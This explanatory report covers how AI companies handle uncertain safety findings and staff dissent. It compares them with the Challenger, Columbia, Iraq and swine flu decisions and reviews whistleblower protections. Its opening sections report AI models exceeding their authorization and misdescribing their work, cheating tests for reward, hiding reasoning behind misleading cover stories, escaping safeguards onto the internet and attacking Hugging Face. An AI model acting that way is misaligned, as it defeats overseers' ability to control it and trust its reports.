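The day before the Times published the emails, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model also fell short in how it described to users the kind of work it had done.

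Jain said that a model that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use, but one that keeps trying may go beyond what its user has authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models but had become worse, or at least not good enough, at staying within its limits. This finding concerned the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities. A model could be well below every capability threshold and still be unfit for release because it exceeds its instructions.

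DT Next's text attributes the decision to security concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. By that account, leaders acted on their staff's concerns and gave up or postponed a product. Neither the researchers' recommendations nor the executives' initial preferences are public, so leaders may have accepted unwelcome advice, or everyone may have agreed from the start.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that week. It had just disclosed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and had paused training of its most advanced models. Its executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A release then would have been hard to defend, whatever the test results.

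Outsiders can't easily judge the finding from the announcement. "Didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a narrow failure, but OpenAI published neither the bar nor the model's score with the statement. A model might have failed to meet the bar by exceeding its authority in one task in 1,000 or in one task in 20.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

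According to these sources, the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, for two main reasons. First, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at getting the reward by cheating. Second, developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch rule-breaking, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story". If that is right, any reassuring test result is weaker evidence, because testers could no longer use the written reasoning to check whether a model had held back.

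Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to use new models only internally or stop training them. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the issue feared leaders would put profit before safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson disputed the idea that holding a model back solves the problem, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, which supports Anthropic's point. But neither spokesperson addressed the employees' fear about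 what leaders would do if safety and profit conflicted.

Two dozen sources is a large number for a report of this kind, so it is very unlikely that Mills was describing the complaint of a few unhappy people. But it does not show what share of staff hold the view, because Anthropic and OpenAI employ thousands of people, some of the sources were outside the companies, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. An anonymous survey asking employees for a probability would be better evidence if it avoided the faults of Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6.

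The article's headline, "models too powerful to ever release", overstated the reporting, because some of the insiders thought the problem was fixable. An executive who saw only the headline would get a more alarming message than the sources had given, and might dismiss all of it as exaggeration.

The report also does not describe leaders overruling anyone. The models it discusses were still unreleased, and leaders had said some of the same things in public. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Altman had praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. The employees' complaint was largely a prediction that leaders would not act on these statements once doing so became expensive.

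### Do companies overstate the danger?

Critics have long accused AI companies of exaggerating what their models can do. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, because it feared misuse, and some outside researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released smaller versions and watched how people used them before publishing the full model that November, so the full release does not show that its earlier caution was unreasonable. The best-known critics were outsiders, not people who had tested the model for OpenAI and found it harmless.

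In 2026 the accusation of alarmism usually concerns AI in general. CBS News reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, called warnings about human extinction "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, said some caution was warranted but the warnings were "becoming a panic". President Trump has called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax".

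None of these remarks disputes a particular test result. Someone could consider extinction far-fetched and still accept that GPT-6 Astra can break out of a hardened web browser. Huang sells chips to AI companies and would lose sales if they slowed down, though that does not make him wrong. Evidence that a company had overstated a finding would have to come from someone who had seen the results, or from comparing the results with what leaders said about them.

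Altman's post about GPT-5.3-Codex can be compared with the system card, which said "cannot rule out", a qualification he left out. He made an uncertain finding sound settled, which made the model seem more dangerous and more capable. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI's testers objected, and they may have seen the post as shorthand for a classification the company had in fact made.

Even if leaders often overstated danger in this way, few staff would have a strong reason to expose it. Employees may feel obliged to speak out, whatever the risk to their careers, if they think their company is ignoring a threat to life, but they will probably do no more than tell a colleague if they think the chief executive's post should have included the words "cannot rule out".

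## What do inquiries in other fields show about overridden technical advice?

Investigators of some failures outside AI obtained the internal documents and questioned the people involved, so we can compare what specialists wrote with what leaders heard. Four American cases are especially well documented. Managers played down a real danger before the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia broke apart, in 1986 and 2003. Officials presented weak evidence as stronger than it was in the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq and the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme. None of the four top leaders heard the specialists' full case against a decision and then rejected it.

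### Challenger: the night before the launch

Morton Thiokol, a contractor, built the space shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings. Its engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rings, making them seal too slowly and let hot gas escape. On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F for the next morning's launch. No shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F.

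The engineers had some evidence from a 1985 test in which they squeezed an O-ring between metal plates, then moved the plates apart to imitate what happens in the joint at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that the engineers had also found jet-black soot behind the main seal after the 53°F flight.

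That evening the engineers presented their data by telephone to NASA managers at the Marshall centre in Alabama, which oversaw the boosters, and the Kennedy centre in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the data and objected to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about 30.

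Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, two of the engineers, kept arguing against the launch until they saw nobody was listening. Boisjoly testified that Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. NASA asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

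Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund told the Commission that on the night before the Challenger launch, his team had instead looked for proof that the boosters would fail, and "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when NASA asked him to. Under a precautionary rule like Anthropic's in 2025, the same lack of proof would have stopped the launch.

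The officials with final authority did not know that middle managers had overridden the engineers. Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, at about 11.30 that night and told him that bad weather might delay the ships that recovered the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered that question settled at his own level. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard at 5 a.m. that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the two organisations had resolved it. The launch director and the head of space flight at NASA headquarters heard nothing about the concern.

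Concerns about the cold had begun to drop out of what senior managers were told a year earlier. In February 1985 Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had increased the probability of gas getting past the O-ring seal, and that the next flight might behave the same way. Thiokol said this is "not desirable but is acceptable". Two weeks later, NASA's top-level review received only one reference to the damage, which gave two reasons for accepting it and did not mention temperature. The papers certifying Challenger for flight omitted the O-ring problem.

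### What the undamaged flights showed

During the teleconference someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also had soot behind a seal, which seemed to undermine the engineers' case. The managers were comparing only the flights with O-ring damage, and these were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The Commission added the undamaged flights:

| O-ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
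|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, because investigators chose the temperature cutoff after seeing the data. But anyone on the call could have drawn up the table from existing records and used it to answer the objection about the warm flight.

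Siddhartha Dalal and two colleagues later did a fuller analysis, which the University of Waterloo uses to teach the risk of judging a trend from part of the data. Using the 23 earlier launches with available data, they estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, their figure for the launch temperature, against about 2% at 60°F. Boisjoly could not supply this kind of number, although the 31°F estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates 22 degrees below the coldest of those launches.

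An estimate like that would have helped the managers more than an argument over proof. Waiting for warmer weather would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points. Assuming a shuttle was worth $2 billion, and leaving out the lives of the seven astronauts, the delay was worth as much as $220 million. The engineers only had to show that the extra risk outweighed the cost of waiting, not that the joint would fail.

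### One in 100 or one in 100,000?

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a shuttle was to be lost. His appendix to the Commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, gives estimates from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and management the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

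Engineers also disagreed with one another. Feynman collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a failure. Engineers at the company that made them estimated 1 in 10,000, engineers at Marshall 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's management again gave 1 in 100,000. The manufacturer's engineers gave a figure 10 times management's, while the consultant's was 100 to 200 times theirs. People's estimates may have depended partly on whether the engines were their own organisation's product.

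A safety officer used the better method of counting past failures. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights by solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100. NASA replied in a technical document that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman noted that it is unclear whether this meant the chance was close to 1 or only ought to be. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost a shuttle on two of them, or about 1 in 68.

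Some at NASA distrusted such calculations on principle. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes the agency's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." An organisation with that attitude will have trouble using an uncertain finding, because its staff can express doubt only as an objection, which senior people can dismiss more easily than a number.

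### Did the managers simply overrule the engineers?

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Many readers took a simple story from the report, in which managers under pressure gambled with lives.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan also began by believing that the Challenger accident resulted from misconduct, but, as she recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004), archival research convinced her that it was a mistake. Her explanation, the normalisation of deviance, is that people gradually come to accept as normal what they would once have treated as a warning. After a flight damaged an O-ring, staff analysed the damage and judged it an acceptable risk. The next successful flight seemed to confirm that judgement, which became a precedent for accepting slightly worse damage.

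Vaughan found that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch in January 1986 had prepared the charts that justified earlier flights. At the teleconference the night before the launch, they were contradicting their own earlier analysis, which makes NASA's disbelief easier to understand. She also found that the formal reviews gradually removed doubt, as thick packs of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level were reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the top.

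Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than the simpler story does, but she sometimes overstates how routine the warnings were. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan argues that colleagues would not have found this alarming, because "catastrophe" was an official category covering more than 700 shuttle parts. But in the same memo Boisjoly also used phrases that came from no classification system, describing the joint's success as a "jump ball" and writing of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight.

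The two accounts also disagree about whether Marshall followed the rules. After serious damage in 1985, Marshall placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and Mulloy then waived it before every flight. Vaughan shows that a waiver was a documented procedure involving extra review, and that the Commission mistook it for ignoring the rule. However, the Commission also found that NASA required Marshall to report such constraints to the programme's managers. Following the waiver procedure did not meet that requirement, and the managers apparently did not know about the constraint.

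The two explanations are compatible if they cover different periods. Normalisation explains why nobody had grounded the shuttle by 1986 and why a temperature limit seemed new and unreasonable. Customer pressure helps explain why Thiokol changed its advice within half an hour without any new test results. An AI company could experience normalisation without customer pressure. If it repeatedly releases models that it "cannot rule out" as dangerous and nothing happens, staff may start to regard the phrase as a formality. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, published in Columbia Magazine 40 years after the accident, quotes Vaughan as writing that mistakes are "socially organized and systematically produced".

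### Columbia: a test with foam 640 times too small

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. When the shuttle returned on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

NASA's original requirements did not allow the space shuttle's external tank to shed foam. But foam came off on most flights, and each safe landing made the shedding look more like a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how two NASA offices classified the same incident in 1992. One called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while the other decided that it was "not considered a flight or safety issue". These findings differ, because accepting a risk implies that one exists, but both allowed the next launch to go ahead.

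While Columbia was in orbit, engineers from Boeing, a contractor, estimated the damage with a tool called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. In the title of one slide, they wrote that test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the tool tended to overestimate damage. At the bottom, in the smallest type, they noted that the foam was far outside the range of the tests. Its estimated volume was 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches for the test pieces.

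The foam was therefore 640 times larger than anything in the evidence for the slide's reassuring title. Crater had predicted that the foam might go right through a tile, but the engineers discounted this because the tool had overestimated the damage from small pieces. The slide also covered only tiles, whereas the foam had hit a reinforced carbon panel on the wing's front edge. When investigators later fired a similar piece at such a panel, it made a hole about 16 inches across.

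The Board thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that lives were at risk. Tufte (2003), in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, highlighted this criticism and argued that serious analysis needs serious tools. Tufte, an expert on presenting data, has long disliked slides. The software deserves only part of the blame, because the engineers could have given the same slide the title "The foam was 640 times larger than anything we have tested".

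Engineers who had studied the launch film suspected damage and wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, according to an extract from the Board's report published by Spaceflight Now. The Board identified three separate requests, which took different routes through the organisation. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked who required the pictures. She found nobody who would claim a formal requirement, and ended the effort. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it.

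Managers wanted evidence of a safety problem before they would ask for the pictures. Like the engineers at Thiokol, the engineers had to prove the danger, but they needed the pictures to find out whether there was any. On 24 January a manager told Ham's team that the analysis showed no threat to the flight, but the team heard much less about how uncertain that analysis was.

The Board found that shuttle managers assumed nothing could have saved the crew. They never examined this belief, yet they treated it as a reason not to look for the problem. Refusing the pictures would have made some sense if they had been right, but the Board worked out a rescue and repair plan that might have brought the astronauts home.

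### Iraq: doubts that reached Congress but not the public

In September 2002 senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons before voting on whether to authorise war. An estimate gives the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies. The agencies wrote this one in about three weeks, finished it on 1 October, and published an unclassified paper on the same subject three days later.

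One dispute was over aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought they were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Experts at the Department of Energy, which had much of the government's centrifuge expertise, thought the tubes were probably for ordinary artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy experts and saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear weapons programme.

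The classified estimate's key judgements included these dissents and named the agencies behind them, but attributed the main view to "most agencies", a phrase that gives equal weight to the CIA and an agency with no centrifuge experts. Leaders could see that specialists disagreed, but not that the people who knew most about centrifuges were in the minority. The Energy Department also weakened its own dissent by accepting, on other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

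The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence showed in its 2004 report on the pre-war assessments of Iraq that the public paper left out more of the doubt.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's weapons programmes | "We judge" that Iraq has continued them | Iraq has continued them |
| Chemical weapons | Probably at least 100 tonnes, but the agencies have little specific information | Probably a few hundred tonnes, with no mention of how little the agencies knew |
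| Aluminium tubes | The Energy and State Departments dissent, with reasons | "Some" specialists disagree, with no indication of who they are |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence doubts that Iraq designed them mainly to spread chemical or biological agents | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological agents |

Removing "we judge" changed the sentence about the weapons programmes from an opinion into a statement of fact, and all the changes in the table made the threat look more certain.

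Senior officials had already spoken more firmly than either document. On 8 September Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on CNN that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". In 2005 a presidential commission found that the daily intelligence briefs for the president and other senior officials had been more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate. The president could have read about the tubes many times before the estimate set out the objections in one place.

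Members of Congress had access to the classified version, but the Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond its five-page summary. Congress voted for war powers in October 2002, and the United States invaded in March 2003. Inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

Better treatment of the dissents would not have corrected the whole estimate. The agencies wrongly judged with "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and the State Department's bureau did not dispute this. The Senate committee found that most of the major key judgements overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it, so much of the error arose before anyone shortened the text. We also cannot assume that a more careful estimate would have prevented the war, because Congress, not the White House,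 had asked for the estimate, and the administration was already making its case for action.

### Swine flu: how a small chance became a national programme

In February 1976 a young soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of influenza. Scientists found that he had a virus like one common in pigs, which they associated with the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that it had infected a few hundred other recruits. Nobody found it spreading outside the base.

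*The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study that a later health secretary commissioned from the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, reconstructed what followed. It found that the government's expert advisers agreed a pandemic was possible but did not tell each other how probable they thought it was. Their private estimates, which Neustadt and Fineberg pieced together, ranged from about 2% to 20%.

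The warnings about swine flu became stronger at each step. On 13 March David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control, sent his superiors a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the following winter. Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that there was evidence of a coming major epidemic and that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country and asked Congress for $135 million.

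Mathews seems to have scaled up the American deaths of 1918 to the population of 1976. This gave a worst-case guess, which assumed that the virus would spread and that it would be as deadly as in 1918, but in his letter he presented it as a forecast. Sencer's phrase "strong possibility" had allowed this, because it can describe something very serious as easily as something very likely.

Before the announcement, Ford met a group of leading scientists, including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two polio vaccines, and invited objections. He then offered to see anyone who preferred to speak privately, but nobody came. Some experts had reservations. At an earlier advisory meeting, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, had raised the possibility of making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread. Sencer did not list this among the main options in his memo.

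The government began vaccinating in October against an epidemic that never came. It stopped in December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. Doctors had linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis, at a rate of roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

The programme as a whole could be defended even if the chance of an epidemic was only 2%. Suppose an epidemic would have killed 100,000 people and the vaccine would have saved half of them. At 2%, the programme would save 1,000 lives on average, at a cost of $135,000 each. The weaker part of the plan was committing in March to vaccinating everyone in the autumn. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for deciding more than they had to and for not planning when they would reconsider. Officials could have agreed in March to store the vaccine if there was no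 sign of the virus spreading by the end of the summer, as turned out to be the case.

Sencer defended the decision in a 2006 article with J. Donald Millar, who had run the programme. They argued that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and that influenza might have spread faster than health workers could distribute a stored vaccine. This is a serious argument against waiting for an outbreak, but it does not explain why officials left the advisers' estimates out of the advice to the president. Ford might have approved the same plan if he had been given an estimate of 10%, but he would have known that the programme would probably prove unnecessary and could have prepared the public for that.

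### The four decisions compared

| | What specialists knew | How they put it | What leaders heard | What leaders decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Cold slowed the seals, and the coldest flight had serious soot damage | "Do not launch below 53°F", without a probability | Top officials heard nothing, and Marshall's director heard that the concern was resolved | To launch |
| Columbia, 2003 | The foam was far larger than any test piece | A reassuring title, with the warning at the bottom of the slide | The strike was no threat to the flight | Not to seek pictures, and to return as planned |
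| Iraq, 2002 | The evidence was thin, and centrifuge experts doubted the main nuclear claim | Named dissents from the view of "most agencies" | Briefings firmer than the estimate, though Congress could read the dissents | To authorise and begin a war |
| Swine flu, 1976 | A pandemic was possible, with private estimates of 2% to 20% | A "strong possibility" | A major epidemic was coming | To vaccinate the whole population |

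Challenger is the only one of these cases in which technical advice was clearly overridden, and middle managers made that decision. Ham stopped the effort to get pictures of Columbia without having heard the engineers' full case. The dissenters on Iraq made no recommendation about war, so there was none to reject, and Ford followed his experts' advice on the vaccination programme. A rule requiring leaders to follow their specialists would have prevented the Challenger launch but not the vaccination programme.

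In all four cases, the people deciding lacked a usable estimate of how likely the danger was. The swine flu advisers had rough numbers in their heads, and Thiokol's engineers had enough data to calculate an estimate. Stating likelihood and confidence separately would probably have helped most with swine flu. It might have made little difference for Columbia, because the analysis that reached managers relied on the wrong tests.

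### The cases that inquiries miss

Governments hold inquiries after disasters and expensive mistakes. When leaders override specialists' objections and nothing goes wrong, nobody holds an inquiry. The record therefore contains far too few warnings that leaders were right to set aside.

A hypothetical organisation makes 1,000 risky decisions, and its leaders go ahead with 100 of them despite specialists' objections. Five of those 100 decisions end in disaster, as do five of the other 900. The objections were valuable because decisions that drew one were nine times as likely to end in disaster as the rest, although 95 of the 100 did not. Whether leaders should have listened depends on how much harm delay would have done. An inquiry that examined only the ten disasters would find that specialists had warned of half of them, which sounds damning, but it could not calculate how often warnings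 were followed by disaster or how much more likely disaster was after a warning.

The decision to launch Challenger would have been just as bad if the shuttle had landed safely, but hardly anyone outside NASA and Thiokol would have heard of the teleconference. If the risk of a joint failure was 13%, the shuttle had an 87% chance of avoiding one. After a safe landing, Thiokol's managers could have cited a flight at 31°F as evidence that the engineers had worried too much.

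Knowing the outcome also changes how people read old documents. The Commission reported that a NASA engineer, Leon Ray, had called the booster design "unacceptable" in 1977. Vaughan found the memo, in which Ray had called making "no change" to the design unacceptable and listed changes that would fix it. The investigators had made Ray's judgement stronger by shortening it, while the people they were investigating had often weakened technical judgements in the same way.

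Witnesses also testify with hindsight. Lucas testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known how strongly Thiokol's engineers opposed it. He may have been sincere, but few officials would say anything else after seven deaths. He also admitted that he had known on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol wanted to wait for 53°F, and that he did not pass this on. The Commission's view that fully informed leaders would probably not have launched is plausible, but nobody can test it.

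The Columbia Accident Investigation Board nearly made a similar mistake. Investigators found seven flights on which foam had come off one particular part of the tank, and five were Columbia's. They were ready to criticise NASA for missing the pattern until they noticed that Columbia had carried the camera needed to see the foam loss more often than most other shuttles. The cameras explain only part of the difference, because foam loss appeared on five of Columbia's 26 photographed flights and two of the other shuttles' 47. Chance would produce a difference at least that large in Columbia's direction about one time in 20. However, Columbia's five flights include the disaster that led investigators to look for foam loss in the first place.

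Researchers can reduce the bias by also studying successes. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, a paper by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, covers failures and successes in monitoring and a method for choosing when a system should give a warning. The swine flu study also helps because it followed a false alarm, but it still concerns a decision that went badly. A precaution that prevents a disaster looks much like one that was never needed, so neither is likely to attract an inquiry.

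The later cases are also not fully independent of the earlier ones. Vaughan worked for the Columbia Board and wrote the chapter comparing the two shuttle accidents, so the Board's use of her theory does not independently confirm it.

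## Can staff contest a conclusion, and what happens when they do?

A tester who thinks a company has described a finding too confidently can record the objection, report it anonymously, tell an outside evaluator or go to a regulator. AI companies and lawmakers have made each of these options partly available, but mostly to people reporting that someone broke a rule. A tester who wrote "25%, low confidence" and then reads "below threshold" in the system card may not be able to name a rule that anyone broke.

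### Channels inside the companies

| Channel | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded dissent | Internal comments on a risk report go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company records the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, but has not promised to record a tester's dissent | Its 2025 frameworks do not mention it |
| Anonymous reporting | Staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Staff can use a hotline under the company's Raising Concerns Policy | Staff can use the helpline for Alphabet's general code of conduct |
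| Talking to outside evaluators | Staff should share most information with METR researchers placed in the company | The company ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, and promised further contracts | Its 2025 frameworks do not provide for it |

The anonymous channels cover different concerns. Anthropic's policy covers breaches of its safety framework. Under the 2025 version, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to board members if the report was about that officer. An update published in March 2026 added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. A tester could use the informal option to question a phrase such as "far from the threshold" without accusing a colleague of misconduct. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff can also raise concerns about how the company implements the framework, which is broad enough to include an overconfident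 summary.

Interviews with outside evaluators could be the most useful channel for a dispute about wording, because an evaluator can compare what a tester says with what the company publishes. But the company decides what staff may discuss. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, Anthropic told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the designs of its models. An employee who doubted a test mainly because of the model's design would have to leave that reason out.

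### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers at AI developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by a model that has escaped control. Capability testers probably qualify, but a communications officer who noticed that a caveat had disappeared from a system card probably does not, and neither do contractors.

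These employees can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Employees can make these reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

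Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. This goes further than the companies' own frameworks, because managers cannot keep a report from the board by deciding that it is unimportant.

If a case goes to court, the employee has to show that their report contributed to the company's decision to punish them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished them anyway for legitimate reasons. That is a demanding standard, and a company could hardly meet it without giving details of the employee's alleged misconduct.

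### Protection in Europe

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects more people than SB 53, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. They need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. They can report to their employer or to an authority, and can go public if nobody acts in time or if the danger to the public is imminent. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025.

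The directive works through national laws, and most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's testers work in the United States. A tester fired in San Francisco could still send a report to the AI Office but might struggle to use a European law to get their job back. The EU Code of Practice partly addresses this. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against workers who inform the authorities about severe risks, and using anonymous surveys to check whether staff feel able to raise concerns. But these are only examples, so a company could satisfy the Code in other ways.

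Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and British law protects workers who report information that they reasonably believe tends to show a danger to someone's health or safety, including one that is "likely" to arise. In 2003 the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely" in this law as more probable than not. A tester who accurately reports a 25% chance of a dangerous capability may therefore have weaker protection than one who exaggerates the chance.

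### Federal proposals in the United States

The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worry AI staff are not illegal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised the same problem in an open letter and objected to confidentiality agreements that stopped them from speaking.

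Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to close the gap in May 2025, the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which went to the Senate committee that handles labour law. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a security weakness, a breach of federal law, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to the public. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and those who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and twice their lost pay.

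The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has supporters in both parties, and 22 organisations wrote in favour of it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* reports that Congress was starting the last three weeks of its session. If the bill does not pass before the session ends, it lapses, and someone will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

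The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on catastrophic risk, could also affect SB 53. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the legislative package behind the act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The act's Democratic co-author has since been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It is unclear whether either version would displace SB 53's employee protections, which are part of California's Labor Code.

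### Would a dispute about wording count?

Suppose testers estimate a 25% chance that a model has crossed a biological threshold, and the company publishes the sentence "The model is below the threshold." One of the testers wants to report this to California's attorney general.

The first ground in SB 53 probably would not cover the report. A 25% chance of having crossed a threshold expresses uncertainty about a capability, and the tester would need reasonable cause to believe that it amounts to a specific and substantial danger. That would be hard to argue if the company has added strong safeguards anyway.

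The second ground is more promising because SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The tester could argue that the sentence presents a one-in-four doubt as a settled fact. The company could reply that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith, which the law accepts as a defence. But the tester is protected even if they lose that argument, provided they had reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law.

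Staff have weaker protection when they report a misleading internal briefing. If an executive summary reduces the 25% to "below threshold" and the company publishes nothing, the tester may have no false public statement to report, even though the chief executive may base the decision on that summary. European law has a similar gap. A company breaks the AI Act if it gives the AI Office misleading information when asked for it, but not if it gives its own leaders a misleading memo, unless the memo contributes to some other breach.

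A dispute about wording therefore qualifies only in some cases, mostly after the company has published. Before then, the tester depends on the company's own procedures and its willingness to tolerate people who use them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Their dispute with the company was over monitorability (how well people can follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes out) and how much outsiders should be allowed to see. It did not concern a capability test.

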